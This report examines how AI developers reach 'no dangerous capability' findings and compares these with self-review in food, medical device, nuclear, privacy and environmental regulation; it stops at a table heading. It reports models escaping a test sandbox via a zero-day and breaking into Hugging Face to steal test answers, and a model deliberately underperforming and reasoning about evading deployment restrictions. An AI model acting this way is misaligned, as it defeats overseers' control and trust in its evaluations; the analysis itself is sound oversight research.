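The report on o3 contains a subtler example. OpenAI used a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor, o1. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The choice of version would therefore have determined whether a developer saw a material gain.

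These criticisms are strong objections to the reports but much weaker evidence that the determinations were wrong. Neither Stein-Perlman nor Reed and colleagues retested the models for dangerous abilities, and the novice trial in the summer of 2025, which included o3, found at most a modest benefit from access to AI. OpenAI may well have been right about o3, although its report did little to justify the determination.

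### Positives without proof

The same companies have also treated models as dangerous without firm proof. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes as the company's first deployment of a system at High biological capability. Only three months earlier, OpenAI had stated that no model so far posed severe risks, and in June it had said that its models were approaching the threshold. It has since treated GPT-5 family models as High in biology.

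OpenAI took longer to reach the same point in cybersecurity. Success on its capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string of text, rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI still judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below High, but wrote that it expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It then judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High as well. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High, because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level.

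A company that only wanted to reach a negative determination would have little reason to predict publicly that it would soon have to reach a positive one. The prediction came true within about three months.

#### Two similar models on opposite sides

The line between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to defend in detail. OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that did severe harm and concluded that attackers always needed three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently. It chose a test for each skill and rules out High unless a model passes all three. Passing them all shows only that High cannot be ruled out, because the simulated networks lack active defenders and much of the clutter of real ones.

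According to OpenAI, GPT-5.2-Codex received a negative determination because it was not consistent enough. In CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, models try to find and exploit flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and the newer model scored 90%. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102. The two models scored the same on the capture-the-flag exercises.

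The two models differed clearly on the third test, a set of 15 simulated network attacks, where GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. The newer model reverse-engineered a modified program without the hints that earlier models had needed, and it kept control of a machine over an unstable connection. But OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if one of 16 attempts succeeds, so the scores don't measure how consistently a model succeeds. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considered other evidence, so the decision may have a stronger basis than the published scores alone.

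Irregular, a security company that tested a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, saw less of a change. Its report, *Model Evaluation*, describes the model as "materially similar" to GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The model did well on isolated tasks, such as simulated network attacks (86%), but did not complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios. Irregular ran the models in different software, which makes its comparison less exact. If Irregular is right, OpenAI put two similar models on opposite sides of the threshold, and was either too cautious about the newer one or not cautious enough about the earlier one.

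### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework sets several requirements for models treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI met some of them for GPT-5.3-Codex, including protections against hackers who might misuse the model. It did not meet another, and within days The Midas Project accused it of breaking California law.

The missing protections are against a model misbehaving without a human attacker, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, the framework lists "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's staff and systems. The entry sets no further condition.

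The next column, which describes the risk, does contain one. There, OpenAI warns that models able to bypass its technical controls could undermine its ability to manage every other risk "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". The framework defines this capability as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction, such as those needed for a cyberattack.

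OpenAI wrote in a note in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability alone required the safeguards. It said it intended to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, and it promised to clarify this in a later version. It said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for it and used substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks.

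#### The allegation and the reply

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released a High model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. The group argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

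OpenAI replied that it was confident in its "compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing process and had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the wording clear. California's attorney general, who would enforce the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

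#### Which side the text supports

The critics' reading fits the framework's wording better. The requirement is unconditional, and OpenAI's reading depends on a condition taken from the description of the risk. The framework also lists the arguments that a report on misalignment safeguards can make, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. A lack of autonomy therefore seems to be something for OpenAI to argue in the report rather than a reason not to write one.

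OpenAI's reading fits the rule's purpose, because a model that can find security flaws but loses track of its plan after an hour is much less likely to escape its controls. The framework also calls its safeguard lists "guidelines", which leaves some room for judgement. But OpenAI explained its interpretation only in the system card for the model to which it applied, so readers cannot tell whether the company had always understood the rule this way.

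#### Whether the model had the autonomy

The evidence on autonomy is mixed. Irregular found that the model "consistently failed to maintain coherent reasoning across multiple stages", which supports OpenAI's position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on difficult cyber tasks and produced new results after tens of hours and 50 million tokens or more. OpenAI also wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

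Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A finding of no long-range autonomy is a safety argument that relies mainly on what a model cannot do, and Apollo warned that the model's gains in sabotage ability might weaken such arguments.

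OpenAI also conceded that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which would not have been adequate for a safeguards report on internal use had one been required. The whole case depends on a negative determination about autonomy, which OpenAI made with substitute tests. Most news reports presented the wider decision as a cautious "yes". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the company's first that "hits" High, a stronger claim than the system card makes.

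### GPT-5.6 Sol, an unnamed model and Astra

The clearest candidate for a wrong negative determination dates from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released or named. They used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers, to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers.

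OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, Nolan (2026) collected the views of critics who thought at least one of the models had reached Critical. A model reaches Critical if it can find and build working zero-day attacks "of all severity levels" against many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

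The breach does not clearly meet the first condition, because one incident does not show that the models can attack many systems. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, believes that the models did reach Critical, but he acknowledged that the flaws they used may not have been severe enough for this condition. The second condition fits better, because the models apparently worked for days without direction, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The framework does not define "novel" or "hardened", so it is debatable whether the attack was novel and its target hardened.

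Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models had met the Critical standard. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review and would publish a technical report. On 7 August OpenAI repeated that it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High rather than Critical.

That statement leaves out the more capable model. OpenAI has since deactivated it, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI cannot have designated the model Critical, because it later described another model, Astra, as the first to reach that level. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI assessed the model and found it below Critical or never made a determination, even though the model was the stronger of two that took part in a real attack.

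The breach is also relevant to the earlier dispute. OpenAI had said in February that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In July, Johnston argued that the models in the breach plainly had it, and asked where the safeguards were. His argument is a good one for those models, but it does not show that the weaker GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

#### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

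OpenAI's handling of Astra, which was not involved in the breach, is the best evidence that the company will make a finding against its own interests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused the activities that did not yet meet stricter security rules, but it did not stop all work on Astra.

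*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on 18 August 2026, described the delays and extra computing that resulted from this and from the company's response to the breach. OpenAI had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and many Astra projects were still on hold. It now monitored every use of Astra that involved tools. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models across the work it covered.

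On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. In expert-led trials, it built one chain of attacks that took over a computer when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

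The precautionary positive finding of 7 August was therefore correct by OpenAI's own later judgement. It is less typical than it looks, because OpenAI made it less than a month after one of the most widely reported failures in its history, when critics and journalists were already asking why it had not declared a model Critical.

### How later reports have changed

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card answers part of Stein-Perlman's complaint. It explains why OpenAI chose its cyber tests, what each test misses and why a pass cannot prove that a model is High. It also describes what changed between a model that received a negative determination and one that did not. For one biology test, it gives the indicative threshold of 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. It says that OpenAI counts a refusal as a success when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, so that refusals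 do not make the model look less capable.

In the same document, OpenAI writes that it can "rule out" High capability in AI self-improvement, which it defines as matching a good mid-career research engineer. It reports two tests, one of contributions to its own code and one of 20 research problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex performed about as well as its predecessor on the first and slightly worse on the second. The document still does not give the score that would have indicated High, and matching a predecessor can rule out High only if the predecessor was safely below it.

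OpenAI explains its "cannot rule out" findings most thoroughly and its "no" findings least. One innocent reason is that a positive finding requires the company to describe new safeguards and justify the inconvenience to customers. But readers need the explanation more when the answer is "no", because those safeguards are then absent. Google's September 2026 card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which gives a conclusion but no new scores for the dangerous domains, suggests that reporting on reassessment decisions has improved less.

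### Is there a lean towards "no"?

The decisions described above, in order of date, are as follows.

| Date | Model | Kind of decision | Result | Developer's reason | Later or outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI GPT-4.1 | Coverage | No | Not a frontier model | SplxAI found it easier to misuse than its predecessor |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Capability (High, all categories) | No | Close to High in biology but below it | SecureBio measured a gain over o1 that OpenAI's version of a test had missed |
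| May 2025 | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Capability (biological weapons) | Precautionary positive for Opus 4; no for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 might be dangerous; Sonnet 4 below the "thresholds of concern" | Stein-Perlman found the thresholds mostly unexplained |
| June 2025 | Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Capability (CBRN) | No | No consistent help at key stages | Reed and colleagues found scores near or above expert level |
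| July 2025 | OpenAI ChatGPT agent | Capability (High, biology) | Precautionary positive | High could not be excluded | OpenAI kept the designation for later models |
| August 2025 | xAI Grok Code Fast 1 | Coverage | No | Limit on lying did not apply to a coding model | Gallagher argues that coding agents make the risk greater |
| November 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Capability (High, cyber) | No | Below High, with a crossing expected soon | OpenAI treated a successor as High three months later |
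| Before February 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.2-Codex | Capability (High, cyber) | No | Not consistent enough | Irregular found its successor similar |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex | Capability (several) | Precautionary positive in cyber; no for self-improvement and long-range autonomy | Passed all three cyber tests; did not show autonomy in substitute tests | Outside testers' results on autonomy conflict |
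| 12 February 2026 | Google Gemini 3 Deep Think (update) | Reassessment | No | Earlier model's evaluations applied | Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later |
| July 2026 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | Capability (Critical, cyber) | No | Assessed as High | Took part in the Hugging Face breach |
| August–September 2026 | OpenAI Astra | Capability (Critical, cyber) | Precautionary positive, then positive | Strong results, then working attacks on hardened software | Confirmed by OpenAI's own further tests |
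| September 2026 | Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reassessment | No | No material gain in the risk domains | Reported programming score rose by about nine points |

A rate calculated from this table would be misleading. Most of these decisions are known because the model was important or somebody complained, and OpenAI's appear most often partly because it publishes more about its decisions.

The precautionary positive findings count against a simple tendency to answer "no". Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted restrictions that they could have avoided by claiming more certainty than they had. But some positive findings required much more of the developer than others. OpenAI had spent months building protections against misuse before it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, so that finding required little beyond what was already in place. The protections against misalignment were not ready, and OpenAI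 found that it did not need them. A developer that says "yes" only when it is prepared would be expected to act this way, but so would a careful developer that prepares early for the risks it considers most likely. One case cannot separate the two explanations.

Astra is the main counterexample, because OpenAI was not fully prepared and had to stop work. A few more findings like it, made when the company was under less scrutiny, would be strong evidence against a bias.

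The best evidence of pressure towards negative determinations comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. He wrote that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. A positive determination could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Both statements deserve some caution, since he was explaining why Anthropic had dropped its binding commitments, and the pressure was one of his reasons. His account is still useful because the environmental studies do not include an insider's description of the motive.

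Nobody has shown that any of the negative determinations in the table was wrong, but hardly anyone has tried, so this is less reassuring than it sounds. To check a determination, an outsider would need access to the model as it was at the time, without its safeguards. Developers retire old models quickly, and OpenAI has already deactivated the one most worth testing.

The table also leaves out every "no" that a developer did not publish. These include decisions about minor updates, models derived from cleared ones, and models that only the company's staff use. If screeners lean towards "no", they would most likely do so in these decisions, because a developer never has to defend a decision it keeps private.

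## How do other safety regulators check firms' own "no review needed" decisions?

Firms in several older industries also decide for themselves whether a product or a change needs an official review. A food company can decide that a new ingredient is safe enough to sell without approval, and the operator of a nuclear plant can decide that new equipment needs no permission. The systems differ most in what happens after a firm decides that no review is needed. The firm may keep the decision in its files or notify the regulator, or an inspector may examine it. In some systems, a separate office decides instead of the firm.

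Most of the cases below are known because something went wrong or somebody sued, so they show how a check can fail but not how often that happens.

### Food additives: no duty to tell the regulator

In the United States, a substance that a company intentionally adds to food normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it goes on sale. The main exception is for substances that are "generally recognized as safe", or GRAS. According to FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)*, qualified experts must generally accept that the evidence shows the substance is safe for its intended use. A long history of consumption can be enough for a substance that people ate before 1958. For any other substance, a company needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as for approval.

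The standard of evidence is therefore strict, but the company applies it to its own product. If it concludes that the substance qualifies, it can start selling it without telling the FDA, though it may choose to send a notice. Henderson (2026) reports in *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* that the agency had filed more than 1,200 of these notices for human food by March 2025. The FDA does not know how many substances are on sale without a notice, but it cites a 2011 estimate of about 1,000.

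*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) looked at who made the safety judgement in 451 notices from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the judgement in 22.4% of the notices, and an employee of a consulting firm picked by the manufacturer made it in 13.3%. An expert panel made it in the other 64.3%, but the manufacturer or its consultant chose the panel's members.

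Nobody independent of the company chose the judges in any of the 451 cases. This is strong evidence of a conflict of interest, but it does not show that any judgement was wrong, because the study did not retest the substances. The study also covers only companies that were willing to show the FDA their reasoning. Companies that sent no notice may have had weaker evidence or just wanted to save time.

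The FDA has sometimes discovered a problem after a product went on sale. Henderson lists the agency's examples, which include caffeinated alcoholic drinks, the herb ashwagandha and dinnerware made from areca palm leaves. The FDA can therefore intervene without a notice, but only if it hears about the product another way.

#### The 2026 proposal to require notice

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore abolishing self-declared GRAS status, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026). The rule that the FDA proposed in August 2026 would still let companies decide for themselves that a substance is GRAS, but they would have to notify the agency, with some exceptions. They could start selling the substance before sending the notice. Once the FDA had filed a notice, it would generally have 180 days to respond,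 with up to two 90-day extensions.

If a company asked the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, it would no longer count as having notified the agency. It therefore could not withdraw the notice to avoid an unfavourable answer and still comply with the notification rule. If the FDA found the evidence insufficient, the company would not have broken that rule, but the agency could use the finding to act against the product.

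For substances already on sale, companies could at first send a short submission naming the substance and its uses, which the FDA would publish without having reviewed the safety evidence. Brian Ronholm of Consumer Reports, an advocacy group, objects that the proposal has no real enforcement against companies that fail to submit a notice. This is a serious weakness, because the FDA cannot easily pursue a company for hiding a substance the agency doesn't know about. Ronholm also says the rule would not apply to chemicals already in food. Henderson's description of the proposal differs, with most of those chemicals needing at least the short submission, though that does not amount to a safety review.

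The rule may also face a legal challenge. In *FDA announces proposed mandatory GRAS notification rule* (2026), the law firm Keller & Heckman lists FDA's authority to require notices as a question it is still examining. The public can comment until 9 December 2026, according to FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026). Under the proposed timetable, companies would not have to comply before August 2028.

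### Medical devices: a note in the maker's file

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through FDA clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Under federal regulation 21 CFR 807.81, a maker that later changes a cleared device needs a new clearance if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change to its intended use.

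The maker decides whether a change meets this test. If it decides that the change does not, it records its reasons in what the industry calls a "letter to file". The maker keeps the letter and does not send it to the FDA, though an inspector can ask for it later. The agency's 2017 guidance advises makers to compare a changed device with the version the FDA last cleared, so that a series of small changes are counted together. Google and Anthropic chose their baseline models the same way.

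Olympus, a Japanese manufacturer, made such a decision about a duodenoscope, a flexible instrument that doctors pass down the throat to treat the bile and pancreatic ducts. On earlier models, cleaning staff had to flush the channel holding the wire that moves a small lever at the tip. Olympus sealed this channel on the TJF-Q180V, which went on sale in 2010, and concluded that the model needed no new clearance. The FDA has said that it did not notice this until late 2013 or early 2014. It then asked for an application, which Olympus filed in October 2014. The instrument stayed on sale in the meantime.

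The seal did not reliably keep out fluid, and bacteria could survive cleaning. In early 2015 a Los Angeles hospital traced an outbreak of drug-resistant infections to the instrument, and some of the infected patients died. *Preventable Tragedies* (2016), by Democratic staff of the US Senate's health committee, counted at least 25 outbreaks worldwide, with at least 250 patients, involving sealed-channel duodenoscopes from Olympus and other makers. The FDA cleared a redesigned version in January 2016, and Olympus recalled the old ones for repair.

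The case shows that a firm's finding that no review is needed can go unnoticed in its files for more than three years while hospitals use the product. It is weaker evidence that a new clearance would have prevented the infections. The FDA would have relied largely on the maker's own tests to compare the device with earlier ones, and might have accepted the seal as an improvement. After the FDA cleared the redesigned version, hospitals still found bacteria on some instruments that staff had cleaned.

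Olympus pleaded guilty in 2018 to failing to file required reports of infections and agreed to pay $85 million. The prosecution did not establish that the company's 2010 decision not to seek review was dishonest. A regulator that never sees such a decision needs injury reports to discover an error, and in this case the firm that made the decision also controlled many of the reports.

### Nuclear plants: written evaluations and sampled inspections

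American nuclear operators must keep much better records. Each plant's licence rests on a detailed safety analysis, and its operator often changes equipment and procedures. Under 10 CFR 50.59, the operator can make a change without permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or meets one of eight criteria.

*§ 50.59 Changes, tests, and experiments*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the criteria. A change meets one of the first four if it would bring "more than a minimal increase" in the likelihood or consequences of an accident or malfunction already analysed for the plant. The others cover new kinds of accident, malfunctions with new results, altered limits for the barriers that hold in radioactive material, and departures from the methods used in the safety analysis. A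 change that meets any criterion needs a licence amendment. NRC staff then review the change, and members of the public can request a hearing.

Operators first screen a change to see whether it could affect anything the rule protects. If it could, they write an evaluation against the eight criteria. A reactor averaged about 475 screenings and five evaluations a year, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), an investigation by the agency's inspector general. About 99% of screenings therefore ended without an evaluation. Nationally, operators completed about 49,000 screenings and evaluations a year.

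The operator must keep its written evaluation, and must keep those for changes to the plant itself until the licence ends. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a report briefly describing its changes and summarizing each evaluation. The report covers changes as the rule defines them, so a modification that the operator screens out probably never appears in it. NRC inspectors also visit every three years and read a sample of the files.

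The baseline is a weak point because the operator compares each change with the updated safety analysis, which already includes earlier changes. Minimal increases can therefore accumulate without ever requiring an amendment.

#### What inspectors missed at San Onofre

Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. In a steam generator, hot water from the reactor runs through thousands of thin tubes and boils separate water around them. The company obtained approval for some related changes to its technical specifications but decided that the replacement itself needed no license amendment. This was the usual practice. Of the 65 American plants with steam generators, 53 had replaced them under 10 CFR 50.59 and only six after an amendment.

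On 31 January 2012, about a year after the replacement, a tube in Unit 3 leaked. The company estimated that the release exposed a member of the public to 0.00005 millirem, against an annual limit of 100 millirem (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). But more than 100 tubes showed significant wear from rubbing against each other, and in June 2013 the company announced that it would close both reactors permanently.

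In 2009, NRC inspectors had already chosen the file on Unit 2's evaluation as one of 35 items to review in their three-yearly inspection, and they agreed with the company on all 35. When NRC specialists read the same file after the shutdown, they found that some conclusions had too little support. The replacement had also changed at least 14 methods of analysis that the screening document did not mention.

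At the national average, two reactors would produce about 2,900 screenings and evaluations in three years, so 35 items would be little more than 1% of them. In this case, the small sample did include the file that mattered. The inspector who read it had followed the official guidance, and told investigators that he might have probed further with more experience. Better training or a specialist colleague might have helped him, but a larger sample would not have.

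Operators must regularly update their safety analyses, and NRC project managers are supposed to review each update within 90 days, along with the operator's report on changes made without prior NRC approval. The inspector general's office also found that project managers in two NRC branches had reviewed only five of the 21 latest updates on time, and that nine reviews had taken more than a year. Only two of the reviews mentioned the reports on changes. San Onofre had sent six updates in ten years, but the NRC had documented only two reviews.

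Two project managers called this work a low priority. One thought another group read the reports on changes, and the other thought the regional inspectors used them for a different purpose. NRC staff also found that San Onofre's safety analysis omitted many changes the plant had made to its steam generators over 25 years, so the baseline that the company and its inspectors relied on was partly out of date.

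#### Whether the "no" was wrong

The NRC never settled whether the company had needed an amendment. A special inspection team examined the file after the leak but did not record a conclusion on this question. The former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told investigators that, in hindsight, the company should have applied for one. The acting head of reactor regulation said he could not tell, because of possible gaps in what the company had screened. Another official said more inspection would be needed and doubted it was worth the cost. The NRC Office of the Inspector General concluded that there was "no assurance" that the inspectors had been right in 2009.

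Dapas and his co-authors, who ran the NRC offices responsible for the region and for reactors, replied a few months later. They wrote that inspectors had found the company's decision consistent with the rule, and that the faults in the file were "tangential" to the leak. The tubes had vibrated against each other because a design error by the manufacturer made heat and flow conditions inside the generators harsher than expected. Nobody had recognised the error, so the company could not have considered it in its evaluation. Dapas and his co-authors also pointed out that operators are supposed to verify a design before applying 10 CFR 50.59, and the NRC cited the company for failing to verify this one.

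This is a good defence of the eight criteria, because an operator that does not know about a flaw will answer all eight as though the flaw did not exist, however honestly it answers. It is a weaker defence of leaving the decision to the operator, because if one of the changed methods of analysis had required an amendment, NRC staff would have examined the replacement before the company installed it. They might have found the error while looking for something else. The former deputy head believed that the design was fundamentally flawed and that the NRC would not have approved it.

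He spoke after the plant had closed, and the inspectors who saw part of the paperwork in 2009 had noticed no problems. San Onofre therefore clearly shows that the regulator's check missed defects in the file, but it only suggests that a full review would have saved the plant.

#### Proposed room for more negative determinations

Dapas and colleagues concluded that the rule itself was adequate. They promised clearer guidance and better training for inspectors, but no increase in routine inspection hours. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rule in two ways, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Operators could use numerical estimates of risk to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some methods of analysis without prior review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models.

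The second change would relax the criterion that caused most of the argument at San Onofre. The NRC argues that an operator may currently need an amendment merely because it has adopted a better tool than the one in its safety analysis, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Under the change, the NRC would review how the operator tests its models instead of reviewing each model. This could use expert time better, but it would make the quality of later inspections more important, and such inspections failed in 2009. The NRC's chairman hopes to have a final rule ready for the commission in late 2026 or early 2027.

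### Privacy: a central office decides

Project teams at the US Department of Homeland Security cannot decide for themselves that a project needs no full privacy assessment. Federal law requires agencies to assess the privacy risks of many systems that handle personal information, in a study called a privacy impact assessment. The department decides whether a project needs one after the team fills in a short form, called a privacy threshold analysis, describing what the project does, whose information it uses and where the information goes.

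The team sends the form to the department's Privacy Office, which decides whether the project needs a privacy impact assessment. The team can argue that it doesn't, but can't make that decision itself. The decision normally lasts three years, and the team must submit a new form sooner if the project changes in a way that affects privacy. By contrast, an Olympus letter to file had no date by which anyone had to review it again.

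GAO reviewed the office in 2007 and reported that its procedures had helped to increase both the number and the quality of the department's impact assessments. That finding does not show whether the office's rulings that no assessment was needed were right. The office relies on the team's description, so it can miss a use of data that the team left out or did not foresee. It is also part of the same department as the projects, and its head reports to the secretary, who wants them to succeed. The department does not routinely publish the forms, so outsiders cannot easily check the office's rulings.

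### Environmental law: published reasons and lawsuits

The environmental laws discussed earlier mostly give the screening decision to a public authority and let outsiders check it. In the European Union, the developer of a project on the screening list supplies information about the project's likely effects, and the authority decides whether they are likely to be significant. Under Article 4 of the Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, as amended in 2014, the authority normally has 90 days to decide and must publish its decision with the main reasons, including when it finds that significant effects are not likely. If the authority relied on the developer's promises to avoid harm, it must describe those promises.

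The duty to publish came after a dispute about a planned hospital in northern England. A local resident, Mr Mellor, challenged the government's decision that the hospital needed no environmental assessment. In *Mellor* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a negative decision did not have to contain reasons, but that the authority had to give them to any interested person who asked. The court reasoned that people cannot decide whether to challenge a decision in court without knowing the grounds for it. The 2014 amendment required authorities to state their reasons from the start.

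Published reasons let a neighbour or a rival expert spot a factual mistake, such as a wetland missing from the developer's map. They are useful only if somebody reads them and has the knowledge and money to object. An authority can also learn to write reasons that sound adequate whether or not the decision is right.

#### Court review in the United States

An American agency that makes a finding of no significant impact under NEPA can be sued, and a judge can order it to carry out the full study. The judge decides only whether the agency's reasoning was arbitrary, not whether the project is harmful.

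The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows that this check can be strong but slow. In 2016 the Army Corps of Engineers found that letting the pipeline cross under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, would have no significant impact. The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sued. In 2020 a federal judge ordered a full environmental impact statement because the Corps had not resolved serious expert criticism of issues such as leak detection. An appeals court agreed in January 2021. The courts found that the Corps had not justified its decision, without finding that the pipeline would leak. By then oil had been flowing for more than three years, and the appeals court did not order it to stop.

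Such challenges have probably become harder to win since *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which the Supreme Court decided in May 2025. The case was about an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. An appeals court had faulted the agency's environmental study for not adequately covering the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed the ruling without dissent. It held that the agency did not have to study the effects of these separate projects and that courts owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of their studies.

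The agency in that case had written a full statement of more than 3,600 pages, so the decision did not concern a finding of no significant impact. But the opinion requires judges to defer to agencies' judgements under NEPA generally, and such a finding rests on the same kinds of judgement. There is a fair argument for deference, since judges are not engineers and lawsuits can delay useful projects for years. That argument is stronger for a long study that many experts have examined than for a short document explaining why the agency won't do a full study.

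### The review designs side by side

| Design | Example | Who decides | Record of a "no" | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | Food additives, current US rule | Company | The company's own evidence | Nobody outside, unless the company volunteers it |
| Notice to the regulator | Food additives, proposed US rule | Company | Notice with the basis for the conclusion | FDA, possibly after sales begin |
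| Record kept | Changes to medical devices | Maker | Letter to file | FDA inspector, if one asks |
| Sampled inspection with periodic reports | Changes to nuclear plants | Operator | Written evaluation | NRC, in summary at least every 24 months and in full if sampled |
| Central decision | Homeland Security privacy reviews | Privacy Office | Threshold analysis and ruling | Privacy Office, before it rules |
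| Published reasons | EU environmental screening | Public authority | Decision with main reasons | The public, once the authority decides |
| Court review | Findings of no significant impact under NEPA | Federal agency | Environmental assessment and finding | A judge, if somebody sues |

A regulator can combine these designs, as most of the systems above do to some extent. The choice depends heavily on the number of decisions. If the NRC ruled centrally on all 49,000 nuclear screenings and evaluations, and each took a reviewer one hour, the work would occupy about 27 people full time. An hour would be far too short for a file like San Onofre's, where a trained inspector missed the problems. A central office with too many files is likely to approve most of them based on the firms' summaries, so firms would in effect still be making the decisions.

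Sampling is cheaper, and it may improve even the files inspectors never read, because a firm does not know which ones they will pick. None of the cases above measures that effect. Sampling is also the only one of these designs that could show, at modest cost, how often firms' decisions are wrong, provided inspectors choose files at random and examine each one closely enough to recognise a mistake.

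Even then, an inspector may find no errors in a sample although many of the plant's decisions are wrong. Suppose an inspector picks 35 files at random, would recognise any wrong "no", and finds none. If 8% of all the files were wrong, the chance of drawing 35 good ones would still be about 5% (0.92³⁵ ≈ 0.05). The inspector can therefore be fairly confident only that the error rate is below about 8%, which at a plant with 2,900 files would allow for about 230 wrong decisions. If the inspector would recognise only half of the wrong ones, the limit rises to about 16%.

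## What can regulators do about an AI developer's negative determination?

A regulator's power over a negative determination depends mostly on its jurisdiction. The European Commission can reject a developer's claim that a very large model needs no special oversight, and since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and test the model itself. California's attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but the state's frontier AI law doesn't expressly let anyone reverse the developer's judgement. A US executive order directs the National Security Agency to set a secret threshold for hacking ability, but developers can decline to hand over their models. British officials test unreleased models only if the developer agrees.

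| System | Models or developers covered | Who decides first | What the developer discloses about a "no" | Can an authority overturn it? |
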